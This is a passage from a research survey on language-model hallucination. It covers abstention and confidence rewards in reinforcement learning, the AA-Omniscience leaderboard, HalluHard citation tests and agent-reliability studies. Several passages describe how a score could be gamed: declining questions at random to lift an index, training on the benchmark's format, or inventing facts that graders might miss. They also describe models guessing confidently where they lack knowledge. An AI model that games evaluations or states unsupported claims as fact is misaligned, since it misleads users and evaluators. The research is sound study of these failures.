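At *r* = −0.5 the models never abstained. The formula predicts this because even a random guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right. Raising *r* to 0.3 cut Qwen3's error rate by 29 percentage points but also lowered its accuracy by about 13.

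At the same reward, Granite learned to abstain on every question. That would be the best policy for a model that couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Granite was right on slightly less than half of the questions, so answering them all would earn a little less than 0 on average, while always abstaining would earn 0.3. But Granite had some ability to tell them apart, since about 71% of the few answers it gave at *r* = 0 were correct, and at 0.3 it stopped giving even those. A reward that makes one model usefully cautious can therefore make another stop answering altogether.

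The test sets had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. The copy trained at 0.3 also looks less impressive when compared with the untrained Qwen3, because it lost roughly one correct answer for every error it avoided.

Wei and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect when they varied *r* for Llama on CRAG with documents. As *r* rose from −0.5 to 0 to 0.5, the error rate fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%, and accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.6% to 50.5%. They concluded that 0 was best, but they judged the models by net score, which also gives 0 for an abstention. A hospital might prefer the model trained at 0.5 because it made the fewest errors.

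Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already does at least sometimes. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never said "I don't know", so the reward had almost nothing to reinforce. Training with *r* = −0.25 raised its accuracy from 46% to 66%, but it abstained on none of the problems. Jha and colleagues then tried teaching the model to abstain before reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning it on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with *r* = −0.5, this model was right on 35% of problems, wrong on 26% and abstained on 39%. Its error rate was 8 points lower than that of the model that never abstained, but its accuracy was 31 points lower. The random examples taught it to abstain, but not when to do so. The study did not test whether caution learned in medicine carried over to mathematics.

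Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, changed the questions instead by adding unsolvable mathematics problems to the training set. They tested whether the models learned to reply "I don't know" to such problems and on other tasks. Such training gives a model a reason to abstain, but noticing that a problem lacks necessary information is different from noticing one's own mistake in a solvable one.

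### Rewards for stated confidence

A model can also learn to attach an honest probability to each answer. Damani and colleagues trained a base model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, to give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. With *c* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, while the same answer given with 10% confidence earns −0.01. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states confidence *q*, the expected reward is 2*pq* − *q*². This is highest when *q* = *p*, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then *p*², so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. Deliberately wrong answers given with zero confidence earn nothing, so the model can't do well by giving them.

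Damani and colleagues used the new reward to train the model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two passages, and removed one or both passages from many of the examples. The model was 62.1% accurate and a copy trained only for correctness was 63.0% accurate, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points for the model and 37 for the copy. Asking the copy to think about its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its gap only to 34 points, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

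On six other sets of questions, including trivia, science and mathematics, the gap was 40 points for the base model, 46 after training for correctness and 21 after training with the new reward. The correctness reward made calibration worse on these unfamiliar questions, as the GPT-4 result would suggest, though on HotpotQA it had narrowed the gap from 53 points to 37. The improvement from the new reward carried over to other subjects, but a gap of 21 points is still large. None of these models abstained, so they still gave wrong answers, and users benefit only if they see the model's confidence and take it seriously.

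Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, reached the same reward from the open rubric that Kalai and colleagues propose. Suppose an abstention earns *t*, a correct answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, and the system abstains whenever the stated confidence is below *t*. Averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1, the score is

*qc* + (1 − *q*²)/2

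Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives 2*qc* − *q*², which equals the reward that Damani and colleagues used. Training with this reward in effect trains a model for open-rubric tests at all thresholds at once.

Wu and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters on mathematics alone. On 100 very hard competition problems, it was right 39.5% of the time, compared with 36.1% for a copy trained only for correctness. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the copy's did, with an AUROC of 0.90 compared with 0.79.

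They then tested the model on SimpleQA. Its accuracy was about 6% both before and after the training, but the AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70. If the model abstained whenever its confidence was below 50%, the published figures imply that it would have answered about 80% of the questions wrongly, or slightly more, before the training and between 40% and 46% after it. So training on mathematics would have roughly halved the errors on obscure facts without teaching the model any new facts. The trained model would still have given many more wrong answers than right ones.

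### Training a model to follow a stated threshold

Wu and colleagues had first tried a more direct method. They put an open rubric with a randomly chosen threshold *t* in each prompt and used the rubric's scores, including the penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer, as the reward. The model became more cautious overall but did not adjust to the threshold, and it abstained too often even when the threshold was zero. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning so many rules at once. Mohamadi and colleagues, who had trained a separate model for each penalty, argued that a single model lacks the capacity to handle all the penalties.

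He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a simpler explanation in the training algorithm. The algorithm generates several responses to each prompt, subtracts their average reward from each one's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If half of the responses are wrong and half are abstentions, the adjusted rewards are −1 for the wrong answers and +1 for the abstentions, whether a wrong answer originally earned −1 or −9. The division removes the size of the penalty, which was the only part of the reward that depended on the threshold.

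The penalty still has some effect in a group that contains correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, but such groups were rare and became rarer during training. He and colleagues therefore dropped the division. Without it, the very large penalties at high thresholds dominated and made training unstable, so the researchers multiplied all the rewards by (1 − *t*)ᵇ and gradually raised *b* from 0 to 1. This scales every reward equally at any given threshold, so the best decision stays the same.

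They trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on mathematics and HotpotQA. Across eight benchmarks, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the smaller model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, and the share of its answers that were correct rose from about 68% to 81%. When the prompt required an answer to every question, it got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% for a copy trained only for correctness. On competition mathematics, wrong answers declined much faster than correct ones as the threshold rose. A single small model can therefore learn to follow an open rubric, which small models had largely failed to do when they were only prompted.

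The result was much weaker for obscure facts. He and colleagues measured how far the accuracy of a model's answers fell short of the threshold, averaged over thresholds from 0 to 0.9. On SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, the larger model fell short by 36.8 points, barely less than the 37.2 points for the copy trained only for correctness. Its net benefit after penalties improved from −0.31 to −0.13 per question because it abstained more often, but the answers it still gave were hardly more accurate.

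He and colleagues think this is because errors on SimpleQA usually reflect missing knowledge, which leaves the model less information to use. But GPT-5-mini separated its better answers from its worse ones on similar questions, so missing knowledge doesn't make the task impossible. The training questions may matter more. He and colleagues trained their models on mathematics and questions with supporting passages, so the models may have learned to notice a failed calculation or a missing passage but not a gap in memory. The Llama model in *TruthRL* was trained on factual questions, and it remained cautious on other factual questions.

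### Errors when the model knows the facts

Some hallucinations have causes that a reward for abstaining doesn't address. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate: Testing Reasoning Against Priors* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, July 2026) contains 2,925 descriptions that could fit either of two similar scientists, except for one decisive fact. One example describes a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did *not* formulate special relativity, and asks whether this is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. A model may answer "Einstein" because special relativity is strongly associated with him.

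The researchers also asked separately about the decisive fact for each scientist. With a low reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong scientist 23.9% of the time, and in 61% of those cases it had answered both separate questions correctly. Across the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, that share ranged from 36% to 80%. Ignorance can't fully explain these errors, because the models could produce the relevant facts when asked directly.

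Two changes reduced the errors without any new training. Putting both scientists' profiles in the prompt brought the error rate to zero in six of the eight combinations and to at most 3.4% in the other two. More reasoning cut Claude's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%. It made little difference to GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse.

The researchers attribute the errors to associations common in the training text, but their evidence is indirect, since they could not examine that text. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, so fame alone doesn't explain the errors. The experiment also forced the models to choose between two names, so it doesn't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use or whether the models would have abstained if allowed.

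A penalty for wrong answers could still help if the model had some sign that it was about to make this kind of mistake, but the signs appear to be weak. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, detectors that used the model's internal activity or the variation among its answers had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.66. A detector that compared the answer with both scientists' profiles reached 0.99. For these errors, checking the answer against evidence is likely to help more than changing the reward for saying "I don't know".

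## What happened when a leaderboard penalised wrong answers

Researchers have trained copies of small models with different rewards, but the companies that build the largest models choose their rewards in private. The argument of Kalai and colleagues implies that these companies will encourage guessing less once prominent tests penalise it. On 16 November 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a test that deducts a point for every wrong answer. In their launch statement, Jackson and colleagues justified the penalty with the same argument about incentives.

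The scores since then are a rough test of the incentive view. There is no comparison group, because every developer faced the leaderboard from the same date, and the models changed in many other ways over the year.

### How the benchmark works

The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. Jackson and colleagues used a GPT-5-based program to write the questions from authoritative sources and then discard ambiguous or easy ones. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The models have no search tool or documents, so they must answer from memory.

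The prompt requests only the answer and states that admitting ignorance is better than answering incorrectly. This falls between a closed and an open rubric because the prompt doesn't specify how much worse an error is than an abstention.

A second model then grades each reply as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. If the reply is "I don't know who proposed this idea, but it could have been either X or Y", the grader marks it as not attempted. An openly uncertain guess therefore neither loses nor gains points, even when one of the two names is right.

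At launch, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero. GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, so it was wrong on about 49% of all questions and had a net score of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, although its accuracy was three points lower than GPT-5's.

A separate hallucination test is easy for developers to ignore, as Kalai and colleagues had warned. Early in 2026, Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one overall score. According to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*, it also removed three tests that AI companies had long cited in their marketing. One of them, MMLU-Pro, gives no credit for "I don't know". The overhaul came close to what Kalai and colleagues recommend, which is to build a penalty for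 wrong answers into the main scores.

As of late 2026, the Artificial Analysis index gives a 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and a 5% weight to 100% minus the hallucination rate. If two models have the same accuracy but hallucination rates of 86% and 11%, the lower rate adds 3.75 points on the 100-point index.

But this formula doesn't reward the same behaviour as the net score. A model that answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 70 right earns 7 index points for accuracy and none for caution. If it instead declined ten questions at random, it would get about 63 right and 27 wrong, and its hallucination rate would fall from 100% to 73%. Its index points would rise to about 7.7, although its net score would fall from 40 to 36. A developer could therefore raise a model's index score by making it decline questions regardless of whether it knows the answers.

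### A year of scores

The table covers some of the leading models. Figures marked ≈ are calculated from the published ones. For example, a model with an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20 must have been wrong on about 37% of questions. The last two rows come from version 1.1 of the benchmark, which has different questions.

| Model | Date of figures | Correct | Wrong | Not answered or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate |
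|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Nov 2025 | 39% | ≈49% | ≈12% | ≈−10 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025 | 36% | ≈31% | ≈33% | 5 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Launch figures | 54% | ≈41% | ≈5% | 13 | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mar 2026 | 55% | ≈22% | ≈23% | 33 | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 57% | ≈37% | ≈6% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Apr 2026 | ≈46% | ≈20% | ≈35% | 26 | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sept 2026 | 67% | ≈24% | ≈9% | 43 | ≈73% |
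| Claude Fable 5.1 | Nov 2026 (v1.1) | 68% | ≈22% | ≈10% | 46 | ≈69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Nov 2026 (v1.1) | ≈59% | ≈5% | ≈37% | 54 | 11% |

Google released Gemini 3 Pro within days of the benchmark, too soon for the new scoring to have affected its training. The model ranked first with a net score of 13, which The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes mainly to its accuracy. Yet its hallucination rate was 88%, as *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports. It habitually guessed and lost one point per error, but still came first because it answered far more questions correctly than its rivals.

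Gemini 3.1 Pro is the best evidence for the incentive view. In the March 2026 figures from Artificial Analysis, its accuracy was 55% and its net score was 33, compared with 56% and 16 for Gemini 3 Pro. The error rate had therefore fallen from about 40% to about 22%, while accuracy had fallen by only one point. If the two models knew the same facts, only about one in 19 of the additional answers that the newer one withheld would have been right. The newer model may have known more, in which case its caution lost more correct answers than the one-point drop shows. Google released it even though an accuracy-only test would have ranked it slightly below its predecessor.

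By November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Those figures imply that it was wrong on about 5% of all questions. Leaving aside partly correct answers, about 93% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 57% for Gemini 3 Pro. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a hallucination rate of 4%.

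By contrast, OpenAI's leading model was no more cautious on this test after five months of a public penalty, although three of the four people who set out the incentive argument worked at OpenAI. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model in the April figures from Artificial Analysis, but the newsletter karozieminski puts its hallucination rate at 86%, slightly above GPT-5's. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that the model knew more than its peers but answered wrongly more often and admitted ignorance less often.

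GPT-6 Astra came first on Jackson and colleagues' September leaderboard, with a net score of 44. Three other entries had the highest accuracies, the lowest of which was 65%, so Astra's accuracy was at most 65%. It therefore got at most about 21% of questions wrong, and its hallucination rate was at most about 60%. That is a clear improvement on GPT-5.5, but Astra may still have guessed on more than half of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

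Anthropic's models were relatively cautious before the leaderboard existed, so a public penalty is not the only possible cause of caution. They did not become steadily more cautious afterwards. Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36%, while the later Claude Fable 5.1's works out at about 73%. Fable 5.1 still came within a point of first place in September because it answered two-thirds of the questions correctly. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 came second in November with a net score of 48, and the accuracy list implies a hallucination rate of at most about 53%.

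A net score can therefore rise in two ways. Claude Fable 5.1 gained mostly by answering more questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon gained mostly by not answering questions it would have got wrong, which is the kind of gain the incentive view is about.

### Whether the test itself changed

Version 1.1, launched in October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the leading models, corrected others and added new ones. It warns against comparing scores across versions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50% and Gemini 4 Carbon's 11% come from different versions.

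Removing easy questions should lower accuracy but have little effect on the hallucination rate, because that rate excludes questions the model answers correctly. New and corrected questions could raise or lower it. Claude Fable 5.1, which has scores on both versions, had a derived hallucination rate of about 73% on the old version and 69% on the new one. One model is weak evidence, but a version change that moved its rate by about 4 points is unlikely to explain a fall of 39 points.

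The grader also changed, from a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at launch to Gemini 3 Flash later. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna replaced it on 6 August 2026. The company said that most models moved by less than a point on the overall index, but AA-Omniscience is only one part of that index, so its scores may have moved more. Gemini 3 Pro's net score had already risen from 13 to 16 by March 2026, with no new model to explain the rise. Small differences on the leaderboard therefore mean little, but none of these changes is large enough to turn a hallucination rate of 88% into one of 11%.

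### Caution or silence

A low hallucination rate can mean that a model answers very few questions. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that small can't have memorised many specialist facts, so it almost certainly reached 1% by declining nearly every question.

Gemini 4 Carbon can't have declined nearly every question, because its net score was 54. But it may have withheld some answers it knew. Its accuracy was about 9 points below Claude Fable 5.1's 68% on the same questions. If Carbon could have matched that by answering everything, it withheld about one in seven of the correct answers it could have given, though the share was smaller if it knew less than Claude Fable 5.1.

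The leaderboard doesn't include a run in which models must answer every question, like the one Kalai and colleagues used for GPT-5-mini, so its results don't show whether Carbon doesn't know the answers or abstains even when it does.

Argon's results suggest that more caution lowered its score. Argon does not have one of the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 46. Since its hallucination rate was 4%, its accuracy can have been no higher than about 48%, at least 10 points below Carbon's. It answered only 2% to 4% of all questions wrongly, but it declined or only partly answered at least half of them. Its lower accuracy might again reflect missing knowledge or withheld answers. In either case, Carbon is the better model when the penalty for an error is one point. Argon would overtake it only if the penalty were at least about 4 points, which corresponds to a correctness threshold of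 roughly 80%. That threshold might suit a hospital, but probably not a student revising for an exam.

### Tuning to the test

The AA-Omniscience prompt is public, and Jackson and colleagues released 600 of the original questions to help companies build more reliable models. A company could train a model to memorise the answers to those questions, or to be cautious whenever a prompt resembles the benchmark's.

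Memorised answers can't explain the latest scores, because version 1.1 leaves out all 600 published questions. It has a new public set, and across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. Artificial Analysis measured this at launch, before developers could train on the new public questions. The comparison shows that the public set is representative, and it could become a useful check on memorisation if the company repeats it with later models.

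Learning the format is harder to detect. A developer could train a model on thousands of other short factual questions, each with a warning that errors are worse than abstentions. The model's score would then improve honestly in one sense, because it would decline questions it would otherwise get wrong. Whether this is gaming depends on how the model behaves when the warning is absent or the answer is longer.

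Companies can also make a model look better by choosing how to test it. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the announcement of GPT-6 Astra came with the note "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", where effort means how much reasoning the model does before it answers. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune that rerunning tests under different conditions suits a company's marketing, and that the model's technical documentation did not always properly explain how OpenAI had run the tests. Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience itself, which removes most of this freedom. Its headline still names each model's best setting, but Astra's two highest-scoring settings were only a point apart.

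We also can't tell from the scores why Google's models changed. Google may have started to reward abstention, rewritten the example answers it trains on, or given its models a better way of checking their own recall. It could have done any of these in response to the leaderboard, customer complaints or published research. A drop from 88% to 50% in a few months, with accuracy almost unchanged, looks more like a deliberate change in when the model answers than a by-product of general progress, since OpenAI's models improved just as rapidly overall and GPT-5.5 kept guessing.

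The year's results support a modest version of the incentive view. A frontier developer can cut confident errors on obscure facts to about 5% of questions with a model that still answers more than half of them correctly, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that useful systems must hallucinate often. But the penalty alone didn't make developers do this. Several kept high hallucination rates while it was in force, and they could still climb the leaderboard by adding knowledge to their models. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reports a rate of 91% for Gemini 3 Flash.

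### Longer answers that need sources

AA-Omniscience asks for a single date, name or number and openly invites the model to decline. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to professional use. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with in-text citations.

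Fan and colleagues built a program to grade the answers. It extracts individual claims, looks up each cited source and reads its full text, including PDFs. A claim fails if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. In one case, a model cited a real paper on SimpleQA for the claim that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, but according to the paper, the test's answers should not change over time. For programming, the researchers counted a whole response as a failure if it used a package or function that doesn't exist. On a sample of about 120 claims, the program agreed with two human graders 97% of the time about whether the source was right and 88% about whether it supported the claim.

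This share of failures is not comparable with the error rate or the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, because a true statement with the wrong citation counts as a failure and a question the model declines adds no claims to the total. But the figures are high, even though the models all date from 2025. The best model without web search, GPT-5.2 with reasoning, failed on 53.8%, averaged over the four subjects. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 60.0% and Gemini 3 Pro on 61.9%.

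Web search lowered the averages to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 and 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. On short questions, search comes close to solving the problem. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with reasoning and search gets 95.1% of SimpleQA right. Longer answers have more room for error even after a successful search. On the research questions, search cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the source still didn't support 51.6% of its claims. The model had usually found a real paper and then misreported what was in it. With search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases, and Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming.

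In the three subjects that required citations, failures became more common in later turns of a conversation, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again later. The model's earlier answers become part of the prompt, and its later answers build on them. In programming, failures became less common in later turns because the follow-up questions tended to narrow to a specific function or bug.

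Some models appear in both benchmarks, so their results can indicate whether caution on short questions carries over to the other benchmark. The comparison is only approximate because the settings differ somewhat.

| Model | Accuracy on AA-Omniscience | Hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience | Failures on HalluHard, no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 39% | 81% | 64.8% |
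| Gemini 3 Flash | 54% | 91% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 88% | 61.9% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku was by far the most cautious of the four models on AA-Omniscience and did worst on HalluHard. Declining short questions evidently did little to stop it from making unsupported claims in long answers, where its lack of knowledge showed. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, but the results are a reason not to assume that a model with a low hallucination rate on one kind of question will have a low rate on others.

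Fan and colleagues' follow-up experiment supports this. They wrote 350 short questions, some about real but obscure artworks and papers and some about invented ones, and found that models abstained much more often than they had in long answers. The models also declined questions about invented works more often than questions about real ones. The researchers suggest that a real but little-known paper leaves some trace in the training data, enough to make a guess worthwhile, while an invented one leaves none. Accuracy-only grading encourages guessing most when a model has this kind of partial knowledge.

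HalluHard doesn't refute the incentive view, because no one had told the models that leaving out a claim was better than making an unsupported one. The instruction to cite sources may even have encouraged unsupported claims, as it did with the post-trained models in the study of fake citations. The paper also doesn't cover Gemini 4, so it doesn't show whether Google's newer models are equally careful in long answers.

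Penalties for wrong answers are also harder to design when the answers are long. Artificial Analysis now runs a test of legal work, Harvey LAB-AA, in which a single material hallucination reduces the score for a memo or other document to zero. A document also earns no credit from a grader who finds any requirement unmet. A model that can't establish a required fact therefore scores zero whether it admits the gap or invents something that the graders catch. If they miss the invention, it may get full marks, so inventing the fact still has the higher expected score.

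## Which view predicts that reliability will lag capability

If one invented fact makes a legal memo worthless, everything in the memo has to be right, and the client will expect the same of the next one. Average accuracy doesn't measure this consistency. Suppose two models each succeed at 60% of their tasks. The first succeeds at the same tasks every time and always fails at the rest. The second has a 60% chance of success on any attempt at any task. An ordinary benchmark gives them the same score, but a manager could delegate the tasks that the first model always gets right and couldn't safely delegate any to the second.

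### Measuring the lag

Researchers tell such models apart by running each task *k* times. Pass@*k* is the share of tasks on which a model succeeds at least once, and pass^*k* is the share on which it succeeds every time. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* and its attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and its chance of succeeding every time is *p*ᵏ.

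| Model | One attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Erratic | 60% | 99% | 8% |

A high pass@*k* indicates peak capability, and the gap between pass@*k* and pass^*k* is one measure of how far reliability lags behind it. A model can also be reliable by signalling that it may be wrong, so a second measure is the share of its failures that it flags. On AA-Omniscience, this share is roughly 100% minus the hallucination rate, or 14% for GPT-5.5 and 89% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

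A stable overall score is not evidence that a model answers consistently. Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times on a sample of models and found that the net score barely changed. With 6,000 questions, the score would be stable even if a model got different questions right each time.

Some lag follows from the definitions alone, because the hardest tasks a model can do are usually ones it sometimes fails. Better models will be able to do harder tasks, but not reliably. It is therefore more useful to ask whether, and how fast, reliability catches up on a fixed set of tasks.

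### What each view predicts

The computability proofs don't predict how often models hallucinate or how that rate changes as models improve. They apply equally to weak and strong models, so they can't explain why capability grows faster than reliability. They don't predict inconsistency either, since the diagonal argument also applies to a model that always gives the same answer to the same question.

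No measurement could refute the theorems, but measurements could count against the claim that the theorems explain practical failures. If the theorems explain these failures, models should fail mostly on problems that no program can solve or that would take impossibly long to solve. The claim would be weakened if models succeeded at very hard problems but failed at ones a ten-line program could solve.

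The statistical theorem predicts that errors will concentrate on facts rarely repeated in the training data, and will become less common as the data cover more of those facts or as search supplies them. The theorem has little bearing on reasoning. Developers can make a model much better at mathematics without teaching it obscure facts, such as people's birthdays, so peak capability could rise for years while errors about those facts hardly changed.

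Calibration also implies some inconsistency. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 70% and samples its answers according to its probabilities, it will be right on about 70% of attempts but will get four in a row right only 24% of the time.

This account would be in doubt if well-calibrated base models erred as often about facts that appear hundreds of times in the training data as about facts that appear once. It would face a less direct problem if most failures of deployed systems involved information in the model's context. The theorem would then still be true, but it would not explain the lag.

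Only the incentive view predicts when the lag should change. As long as headline scores give no credit for admitting ignorance, developers can raise accuracy without raising the share of failures that their models flag. Once those scores penalise errors and developers train for them, that share should rise even if accuracy doesn't improve. It would count against the incentive view if changing the reward didn't raise the share, or if the share rose just as fast at companies that kept rewarding guesses.

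So far the evidence on flagging mostly favours the incentive view. Small models trained with different rewards behaved as it predicts, and Google's models became far more cautious on AA-Omniscience, though GPT-5.5 did not. In the benchmark's first results, Jackson and colleagues also found that general ability did not reliably predict a low hallucination rate, which would be surprising if flagging came automatically with capability. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that scores below the frontier on most tests, had one of the better net scores, while the more capable MiniMax M2 did poorly.

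The view predicts much less about consistency, because the proof that guessing beats abstaining compares two responses to a single question. One could add that a steady model and an erratic one can get the same accuracy score, so a developer guided only by that score has no reason to prefer the steady one. But even if benchmarks overlook consistency, it doesn't follow that penalizing wrong answers would make a model steadier.

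### Easy questions, sixteen times over

In *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google team (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently 18 models answered questions that most people find easy. The 544 prompts form 136 families of four, each with a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs, and the model must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

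Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that a model passes a family only if it gives 16 correct answers, four to each of the family's four prompts. The models could not search the web or run code.

The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. They all scored 100% on the looser measure, which credits a model for solving a family at least once. On the strict measure they averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 models passed only 18.6% of families. Gemini 4 Carbon, which flagged most of its failures on AA-Omniscience, passed 80.5%, so caution about obscure facts doesn't guarantee consistency on easy questions.

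These results are better than the single-try scores might suggest. Astra was right 97.8% of the time, so if its errors were random, it would give 16 correct answers in a row for only about 70% of families. Its errors must therefore cluster in a few families, and it is dependable on the rest. That helps anyone who can identify the difficult kinds of question in advance.

The exam also overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Faisal reports that people make mistakes on the seed questions too, with human raters averaging 90.8% on a single attempt. A person who made random errors at that rate would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time.

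About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from errors of visual perception. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that misjudged positions, directions and paths accounted for 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects for 23%. The share of wrong answers that came from visual errors is higher than the share of prompts with pictures, which is 58% (316 of 544).

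Neither main view was meant to explain such failures. Counting mugs is well within the limits of computation, and the number of mugs isn't a rare fact that the model had to memorize in training, because the picture is in the prompt. The broader theory of Kalai and colleagues does cover models that are poorly suited to their task, like the one that miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, but it gives no reason to expect vision to improve more slowly than mathematics.

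Incentives might explain why a model replies "five" when it should reply "I can't tell which mugs are steaming", but they don't explain why it miscounts. The exam doesn't encourage the honest reply, because a model that admits it can't read the sign fails that family of questions, just as a model that names the wrong colour does.

Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning reduced visual errors far less than errors on text and symbols. This is probably because a model reasons from an internal representation of the picture. If that representation leaves out a mug, reasoning for longer won't recover it. Better image processing, or a tool that lets the model zoom in, may help more with these errors than a new scoring rule.

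### Two years of agents

Humanity's First Exam covered only models available in late 2026, so it can't show a trend. The best evidence of a trend comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study that tested 15 models released over 24 months by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model worked as an agent, meaning it could take actions, such as opening a web page or issuing a refund, and use the results to choose its next action.

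The agents worked on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent deals with a simulated airline customer and can change bookings in a database. The researchers used only the 26 airline tasks that earlier work had verified, because the other 24 of the original 50 contained errors.

They ran every task five times, then ran it again with reworded instructions, simulated tool failures and altered data formats. After each task the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. From these runs they calculated three scores between 0 and 1:

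- Consistency: whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources.
- Predictability: how closely the agent's stated confidence matches its success or failure on each task.
- Robustness: how much of its accuracy survives rewording, faults and changes of format.

Overall reliability is the average of the three. Rabanser and colleagues found that it improved only slightly in two years, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and showed almost no improvement on GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The table gives some of the tracker's figures for three of the 15 agents.

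| Agent | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Same outcome in repeated runs | Calibration | Telling successes from failures (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Most reliable | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

The most accurate agent succeeded almost five times as often as the least accurate, but its reliability score was only 0.16 higher. Part of this contrast arises because even the worst agent scored 0.69 for reliability, which left little room to rise. Reliability still lags, though less dramatically, when scores are measured by their distance from perfect. From the least to the most accurate agent, that distance shrank to about a quarter of its size for accuracy and about half for reliability.

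The consistency score is also high for an agent that fails every time. For a task with a success rate of *p̂*, the score for repeated outcomes is (2*p̂* − 1)², so an agent that fails on all five runs scores 1. A better model that succeeds on four of the five scores only 0.36, although any user would prefer it. This is how the least accurate agent could score 0.80. Some of the apparent stagnation may therefore come from models that used to fail consistently and now succeed most of the time. Under pass^*k*, that change would appear as little or no improvement, but never as a decline.

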